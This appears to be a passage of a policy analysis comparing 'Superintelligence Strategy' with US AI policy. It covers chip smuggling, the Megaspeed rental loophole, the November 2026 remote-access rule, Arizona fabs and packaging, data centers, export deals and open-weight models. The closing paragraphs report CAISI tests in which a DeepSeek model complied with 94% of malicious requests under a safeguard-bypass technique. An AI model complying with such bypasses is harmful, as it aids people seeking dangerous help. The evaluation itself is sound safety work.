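Criminal cases give a minimum estimate of how many chips are smuggled. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The government said it had stopped two more shipments, including one of 50 H200s. On December 8, the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department disclosed that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a larger scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

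The total is probably much larger. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is this wide because nobody had a count of where the chips were, which is a reason to keep the records the paper proposes.

### Megaspeed and the rental gap

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore sell time on its chips to a company in Shenzhen that would have needed a license to import them.

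BIS did control purchases by Chinese companies abroad. In June 2026 it confirmed that sending advanced chips anywhere outside the United States requires a license if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026)). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to receive the chips, but it could rent chips owned by a Singaporean firm without one.

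Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, used this gap to put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centers across Southeast Asia and sell the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have been sent to China.

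That last suspicion is separate from the rentals, because shipping the chips to China without a license would already have been illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia. Democrats on two House committees have since asked Commerce whether anyone halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators.

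The case supports the paper's request for more inspectors, since the visit came at least five months after the investigation opened. It also shows that the paper's scheme could miss remote use. Chips that report their location would have shown whether Megaspeed's hardware had left Southeast Asia, but a chip in Malaysia used remotely by a company in Shenzhen would have passed every location check. Hendrycks and colleagues would require a license that names the chip's recipient, which does not necessarily identify the recipient's customers.

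### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the rental gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect before the public had commented. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The embargoed countries, listed as Country Group D:5 in the export regulations, include China, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be anywhere, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

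The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which a data center reaches with about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Under the earlier assumptions for a large training run, 760 H200s would need about 50 years to match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. The rule therefore doesn't affect small customers but covers anyone who rents enough chips to train a leading model.

Several provisions are meant to stop companies from working around the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that data centers count as one if their operator has networked them to work as a single unit. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original sale. A company also cannot avoid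 the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, although low American content sometimes exempts a product from export rules.

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. This is the rule's closest equivalent to the paper's tracking system, but it requires them to learn about companies, and none of the rule's main provisions requires chips to report their location.

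A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of 20 unconnected data centers, for a total of 14,000. Training one model across them would be difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, but running finished models would not be. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees, if their operators report and do due diligence. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how the chips are used.

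A second provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any recipient in these countries, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

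The third rule tightens the checks on chip factories. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip, the regulations presume it is a restricted data-center chip unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. The rule gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for them to get chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces most of the world's advanced chips. The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

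BIS dated its announcement November 15 and filed the rule for public inspection on November 16. The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19, a day after TechSpot reported that it was already in effect. According to Johnson, companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses. The rule gives that period, which runs to February 17, 2027, to data centers that were already serving the restricted customers. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still revise the rule.

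### A rule that Commerce resisted

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to act. TechSpot reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was obstructing action on Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that publishing the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

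The dispute matters because BIS must now enforce the rule. Officials will consider each application for the new data center licenses on its merits, with no presumption of denial. If the reports that BIS leaders hurried H200 approvals over other departments' objections are right, the same office could weaken the new rule through the licenses it approves. On November 20, Trump described a much stricter policy, saying that the administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promising "tremendous penalties", but he gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his own officials.

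### China or rogue actors

The rule formally covers some of the rogue actors that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about, since Iran and North Korea are on the embargo list. But its design makes sense mainly as a measure against China. Megaspeed's customers were Chinese, and the threshold is far above what a terrorist group would need. A server with eight H200s, enough to run many capable open-weight models, uses about 1% of the allowance. The data center test would not apply to a group based outside the listed countries, however many chips it rented.

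The stated reasons for the rule also concern foreign governments. According to its text, companies from countries of concern might help their governments develop weapons of mass destruction, alongside cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the rule "sends a message to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and would protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

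The paper is not entirely consistent here either, since it proposes enlisting China to help guard chips, but its one example of smuggling ends there. It models that partnership on the American program that helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. American officials could cooperate with China in this way while restricting its chip supply, as they did with Moscow during the Cold War. The November rule includes no such cooperation, and Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

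## Building chip factories and data centers in the United States

*Superintelligence Strategy* and the Trump administration both call for making AI chips in the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose subsidies, and the administration has relied on these along with tariffs and a government shareholding. It has also promoted data center construction, which their competitiveness chapter does not cover.

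### The Taiwan argument

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to subsidize factories at home because Taiwan is the sole source of high-end AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. According to the paper, many analysts see a double-digit probability that China will invade the island within a decade. If an invasion cut off the West's supply, China would still be producing chips, because it spends heavily on its own chip industry. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could turn the West's lead in AI into a decisive Chinese advantage.

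The reversal would take time, because chips already in American data centers would keep working. Suppose American companies had ten times as much computing power as Chinese companies on the day of an invasion and could add none afterward. If China's computing power doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. If the United States waited for an invasion to start building chip factories, it would probably be too late, because a factory takes longer than that to reach production. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

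One objection is that American chip factories could make Taiwan less safe. Some Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because the United States has a strong reason to defend an island whose chips it needs. If it needs them less, Washington may become less willing to fight and Beijing less cautious. Superintelligence Strategy does not address this. The objection has limited force for now, because the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future, thanks to its cluster of suppliers and skilled workers.

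### Grants, shares and tariffs

The Action Plan's passage on chip factories, in the AGORA copy, gives three reasons for bringing them back: jobs, technological leadership and protection from "disruption by foreign rivals". The last is close to the reason given in Superintelligence Strategy, though the passage does not name Taiwan. The passage proposes no new subsidy, but recommends that the office running the CHIPS Act of 2022 seek a strong return for taxpayers and remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from the projects it funds. Under Biden, for example, companies seeking large grants had to plan child care for their workers. The office could not remove the act's ban on expanding advanced chip production in China, because Congress had written it into the law.

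In March 2025, Trump urged Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. That July, Congress instead raised the act's tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of eligible investment for companies that start construction by the end of 2026. On $20 billion of eligible spending, the credit is worth $7 billion. That is more than the $6.6 billion grant TSMC received under the act, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. The larger credit is the step that best matches the paper's proposal, because it lowers the cost of a domestic factory and pays only companies that build one.

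The administration took a different approach with Intel, the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own factories. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy just under 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The government had already promised Intel this money, $5.7 billion of it in CHIPS grants not yet paid out and $3.2 billion through a program to make secure chips for the military.

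The deal was a good investment for the government, with Intel's shares trading above $40 in January 2026, about twice what it had paid. It was less clear that the deal would get factories built. The new agreement dropped the construction milestones attached to Intel's original grant, and Intel had already postponed its planned Ohio factories until at least 2030. The government did get the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company's ownership of its factory business fell below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling that business. Intel began mass production of its most advanced chips, called 18A, in Arizona in the fall of 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. A healthy Intel could eventually give Nvidia and AMD an alternative to TSMC, but they still relied on TSMC for their main AI chips.

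Tariffs put pressure on TSMC. In March 2025 the company pledged $100 billion for Arizona on top of an earlier $65 billion. CBS News reported that Trump said the same chips would face a 25% tariff if they came from Taiwan, and that Lutnick credited the tariffs for the pledge. In August Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies that built in the United States.

The tariff Trump imposed in January 2026 was much narrower. It charged 25% on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centers, research and startups. A broad tariff would have raised the cost of the data centers the administration also wanted. Because of the exemptions, the tariff fell mainly on chips passing through the country, such as the H200s bound for China, and gave American buyers little reason to switch to American-made chips.

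The trade deal with Taiwan, also from January 2026, tied tariffs more directly to factories. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, lists $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and offered relief from any chip tariffs. A Taiwanese company building an American factory could import 2.5 times the factory's planned output free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its output once the factory was finished. For a plant designed for 20,000 silicon wafers a month, the company could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. Like a subsidy, the exemption rewards a company for each unit of capacity it builds, but its value depends on a credible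 threat of tariffs.

It is hard to tell how much these measures changed TSMC's plans. In July 2026 the company pledged another $100 billion, bringing its total to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants. The Commerce Department attributed the increase to the trade deal. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, thanked the administration but said the investment was meant to support strong demand from American customers. He had given the same reason in January for moving up production at the second Arizona factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. The AI boom might have brought much of this investment without a tariff.

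TSMC and the White House disagreed about the total. On December 4, 2026, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the July pledge and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion.

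### What Arizona can make

Dollar pledges say little about the supply of AI chips, because an AI chip has several parts and factories in different countries make them:

1. A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies, which do the calculations.
2. A memory manufacturer stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory. Most of this comes from South Korea.
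3. An advanced packaging plant joins the dies and the memory so closely that data can move between them at several terabytes per second.

TSMC's Arizona site can so far do only the first of these. It produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported the same of the GB300, a newer Blackwell model. TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona was still in early construction in December 2026. If packaging counts, the share of Nvidia's leading AI chips made in the United States was therefore close to zero in late 2026.

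No one has published a figure for the share of AI dies made in Arizona. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan. Arizona shares the rest with TSMC's other overseas plants, so it has well under a tenth of the company's capacity.

Packaging matters more than these shares suggest. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, but only about 12% of advanced dies. Most advanced dies go into phones, laptops and other products, and manufacturers can shift some of that production to AI.

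Apple's orders show how much production TSMC could shift. The company expects to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Suppose that they average 100 square millimeters each. A B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimeters each, or 1,600 in total. The same area of silicon would provide dies for:

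100 million × 100 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 6 million B200s.

The real number would be much lower, perhaps 2 million, because a single defect can ruin a large die and some of Apple's chips are smaller than 100 square millimeters. That is still more than twice the number of chips that BIS approved for China. In an emergency, Arizona could make many AI dies, but without Taiwan's packaging plants few would become working chips. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, and Amkor has packaging plants in South Korea. Nvidia would probably have to adapt its designs to use these plants, and the chips would still need memory.

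The main American projects have the following schedule:

| Project | What it makes | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC factory 1 | 4 nm dies | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC factory 2 | 3 nm dies | Building finished, equipment to follow | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC factory 3 | 2 nm and A16 dies | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC factory 5 | Not specified | Groundbreaking on December 4 | No public date |
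| TSMC packaging plant | Finished chips | Early construction | No public date |
| Amkor packaging campus | Finished chips | Under construction | Early 2028, by Amkor's 2025 schedule |

A smaller number of nanometers (nm) indicates a newer manufacturing process, and A16 follows 2 nm. Chip production can begin long after a factory building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second factory in 2025 but did not plan to start moving in equipment until the end of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Equipment for the third factory is due in September 2027. These factories also need experienced engineers, some of whom will have to come from Taiwan on visas.

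The Arizona site is also a generation behind. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a 3 nm process that the site will not offer until the second half of 2027. By then, TSMC's Taiwanese factories will have been making 2 nm chips for well over a year. Before the July 2026 expansion, Wei expected Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips once the project was complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Most of that capacity would still be in Taiwan, but Arizona's share would be enough to keep American AI companies supplied at a reduced rate.

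Companies began to deal with the packaging gap in 2026. In June, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). In July, Nvidia agreed to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion for capacity in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). In September, Amkor raised its planned investment to about $12 billion and nearly tripled its planned floor space. The CHIPS program had awarded Amkor up to $407 million, about 6% of TSMC's grant, even though packaging was the scarcer capacity.

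The United States is unlikely to both fabricate and package AI chips in large numbers before 2028, and most of the memory in those chips will probably still come from Asia. Until then, an invasion of Taiwan would do most of the damage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### The data center order

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses data centers mainly as possible targets of sabotage. It probably doesn't propose building more because, as it notes, some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The Action Plan justifies its infrastructure pillar by arguing that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid quickly.

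Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run around 50,000 of them. Under the earlier assumptions about a training run, those chips could perform about 70% of the estimated computation for Grok 4 in 90 days. A data center of this size qualifies for the order's benefits if its developer commits at least $500 million. Nvidia's Huang put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion in 2025, which implies at least $5 billion for 100 megawatts, so almost any data center this large would meet the spending requirement. Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve data centers can also qualify.

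The order acts on several parts of the permitting process:

- Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of their major actions, which can take years. The order has agencies identify categories of data center work that can skip a full study. It also presumes that a project is not a major federal action if federal money covers less than half its cost.
- More projects can enter FAST-41, a program that publishes a timetable for every federal permit a project needs.
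- The Environmental Protection Agency is to ease rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws, and help developers reuse polluted industrial land.
- The Army Corps of Engineers is to consider a general permit for building on wetlands, so that developers need not apply individually.
- The Commerce Department is to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, while the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments offer land.

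These changes have limited effect because a company that builds on private land with its own money often needs few federal permits. Local governments control zoning, and states regulate most utilities. The wetlands measure also fell short of the plan, which proposed a permit that would fit "the size of a modern AI data center." In January 2026 the Army Corps added data centers to an existing general permit but kept the permit's half-acre limit on wetland loss.

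The largest private projects began before the order. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers with 10 gigawatts of capacity. Its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year. At Huang's price, that would buy 11 to 13 gigawatts, although some of the money was for other equipment and for projects in other countries.

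### Federal sites and power

The Energy Department chose four sites for data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four were part of the nuclear program and have land, security and some electrical infrastructure. The department had hoped to have data centers operating on its land by the end of 2027. In October 2025, the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres at five bases.

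The most ambitious federal project is at a fifth Energy Department site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. In March 2026 the department announced plans with a SoftBank subsidiary for a 10-gigawatt data center campus there. Gas plants would supply 9.2 gigawatts of the power. They would cost about $33 billion, with funding from Japan under its own trade deal with Washington. The campus would have as much capacity as the entire original Stargate plan, but it will take years to build.

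Electricity is a harder problem than land. A developer can build a data center in about two years, while a new power plant or transmission line often takes longer. The Action Plan recommends keeping old power plants open, getting more out of existing lines and connecting reliable new sources faster. The Energy Department has used emergency powers to stop several coal plants from closing, starting with one in Michigan in May 2025. The Michigan plant's owner put the net cost at $80 million over about four months, which electricity customers across the region would have to cover. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will sell its 835 megawatts to Microsoft.

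Electricity supply has become tight in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to be available in future years, and the price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027, the maximum its rules allowed. Even at that price, PJM fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target.

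Customers' electricity bills made data centers a political issue. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed by local opposition in the second quarter of 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data centers of more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The administration responded to complaints about cost with a White House pledge, signed by seven technology companies in March 2026, to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators decide how utilities divide most of these costs among their customers.

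The new data centers also make American companies more dependent on Taiwan while they wait for production in Arizona, because each new gigawatt needs about 500,000 Blackwell chips and nearly all of them are finished on the island. But chips already installed in Texas or Ohio would survive an invasion, and a large stock of them would give the United States more time to build factories. The buildout therefore provides partial, though probably unintended, protection against the loss of Taiwan's supply.

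### What Washington asked for in return

These tools differ in who pays and in what the government can require. Taxpayers fund grants and tax credits, and the government can make payment conditional on a working factory. A government shareholding can earn the money back, but it gives the company no particular reason to build. Tariffs cost the Treasury nothing, but they raise prices for companies that buy chips. A president can also lift tariffs as quickly as he imposed them, which makes them a weak basis for a factory meant to run for decades. Faster permits cost little, but they cannot provide turbines or secure a county board's approval.

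Washington can also attach safety conditions to federal land and money. In January 2025, President Biden ordered that companies building frontier AI data centers on federal sites protect their laboratories and evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there. Those conditions resembled the information security and testing that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed two months later. Trump's permitting order revoked Biden's order without replacing the safety conditions. It still allowed data centers on federal land, and the Action Plan added a ban on foreign adversaries' technology in the infrastructure. The plan also recommends standards for highly secure data centers, but only for military and intelligence use.

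## Exporting American AI and releasing open models

To get other countries to build on American AI, the Action Plan also recommends selling the full "stack" (chips, models, applications and technical standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and it encourages developers to release open-weight models. Superintelligence Strategy proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium and banning the release of models with the skill of an expert virologist. The two positions are easier to reconcile on chips than on model weights.

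### Uranium and the "unforced error"

Treating AI chips like uranium would still allow countries to trade them. Countries sell uranium for power plants, but exporters coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, track shipments, and measure quantities before and after transit. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar controls on chips because they think computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. They also suggest that superpowers compete in chip production instead of each trying to be the only one with capable AI.

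In the AGORA copy, the plan calls a failure to meet other countries' demand for American AI an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. A government that ran its hospitals and ministries on Chinese systems would then depend on China for upgrades and support. In return for access, the plan says, allies should adopt American export controls and not sell China what American companies are barred from selling it. It suggests tariffs against countries that refuse.

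The threat of Chinese competition in chips was weak in 2025 and 2026, because China was short of chips and had few to export. The threat is stronger in models, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's export order of July 23, 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program. The department announced it on October 21, the last day allowed, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could apply from April to June 2026 under rules in the Federal Register (2026). They had to form a consortium that could supply all five layers of a package:

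- chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware or infrastructure;
- systems for preparing and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and systems;
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or defense.

The lead company must be American and have no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join, but no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only for its home country. This could appeal to governments that want American chips while still supporting their own AI companies.

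A package meets the program's test for American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Packages built on Nvidia chips may not reach 51% as long as TSMC finishes the chips in Taiwan. The Commerce Department can still approve a package that falls short.

Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards they will meet. They must also identify products, destinations and uses that might raise export control problems. The selection criteria do not include testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

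Selected consortia get help from American diplomats, priority review of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders. They can request loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Selection guarantees none of these, and each agency applies its own standards. The Action Plan called for the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, which lends to and invests in projects abroad, to take part.

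Commerce received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and they warned that the departments of Commerce and State lacked the staff for their growing commercial work (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). On November 16, Commerce named 33 consortia. The 19 companies leading them include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*).

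By then the program had been renamed the American SI Exports Program. A presidential order that September had replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term covers all AI, including ordinary business software, and is unrelated to superintelligence as the paper defines it.

Each of the 33 consortia had to name a target market, which could be a country, a region or the whole world, but none needed a customer. Commerce will offer their packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". On November 30 the department opened a second route for companies that already have a specific deal in mind, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

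Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce's package of cloud service, data tools and AI agents illustrates the problem, because the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Federal help matters more where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology. The rules treat such markets as a stronger case for support but do not limit the program to them.

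### The end of the diffusion rule

The Biden administration had planned to ration AI chips by country. Its diffusion rule, published in January 2025, put few limits on 18 close allies and kept strict controls on China and other embargoed countries. Most other countries had a default limit of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. Companies that met security standards could exceed that limit. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that a developer had published.

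The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, although it remained in the regulations until November 2026.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not call for national quotas, so the repeal did not in itself contradict it. The rule's security standards were closer to the paper's recommendations, because they rewarded companies for protecting their chips. Without the rule, Washington had to negotiate such terms country by country.

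### Chip deals with the Gulf states

Trump toured the Gulf in the week of the repeal. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company.

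In July 2026 Washington went much further for the UAE, whose government and approved companies no longer need licenses for AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE also became the first Arab country in A:5, an export group for America's most trusted partners, according to Ata in *Major US boost for UAE*. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026.

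The decision was controversial. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, said it was unclear what the United States had received in return. Core42 said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule also committed the government to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that MGX had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify.

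Saudi Arabia's purchases also grew in October 2026, when Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). That is enough power for about 42,000 Blackwell chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each.

Qatar followed on November 23. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000, and data centers run by American companies in Qatar can receive up to 200,000. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

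The announcement does not specify which chips QAI would receive. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would have over four times the processing performance that the diffusion rule allowed a country by default. Under the earlier assumptions about training, in 90 days they could perform about 1.4 times the computation estimated for Grok 4. That would be enough for Qatar to train a model on the scale of the largest ones of mid-2025, although it would also need skilled researchers.

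### Exports under license

Qatar's deal is broadly compatible with *Superintelligence Strategy*. Officials know who will receive the chips, and the operators must control access and check their customers. The paper would also require a record of each chip's location and regular inspections, which the announcement does not mention. American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips, so much of the computing power will stay under American control even though it is abroad.

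The UAE's exemption fits the paper less well, because the paper would exempt companies from licensing only if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials also lose the information in license applications unless companies have to report it another way. But under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an operator in Abu Dhabi would still need a license to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

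Developers can sell access to models in a similarly controlled way. If a foreign customer uses a model over the internet, the developer keeps the weights, screens requests and can close the account. A model stored in a foreign data center is riskier because an insider might copy the weights. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but describes protection against a superpower's spies as implausible.

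### Open-weight models after the Action Plan

The Action Plan favors open-weight models because startups can adapt them, companies can use them without sending sensitive data to another firm, and researchers can examine how they work. It also argues that such models could become global standards, which gives the United States a strategic reason to want good ones. It lets developers decide whether to release their models.

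Washington then helped fund open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science. The export program also accepts open-weight models but restricts them by origin, regardless of capability. An American company can build a package around a French model, for example, if it handles deployment, security and support. The Commerce Department will not approve a package with a model from a Chinese developer.

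None of these measures limits what a developer may publish. The diffusion rule had come closest to a federal control on model weights, but it exempted published weights. Criminal law prohibits distributing instructions for a weapon of mass destruction to someone who intends to use them in a violent crime. But the offense depends on the distributor's intent or knowledge, so it would rarely apply to a company releasing a general-purpose model.

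Open-weight models may already have passed the paper's proposed limit. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other groups published a test of practical virology. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Even if the delay in virology was closer to a year, open-weight models would have matched o3's score during 2026. A high score is a reasonable indication of expert-level knowledge, though it does not prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

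The gap was larger in hacking in 2025. That September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Models improved so much over the following year that this result is a poor guide to what open models could do by late 2026. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

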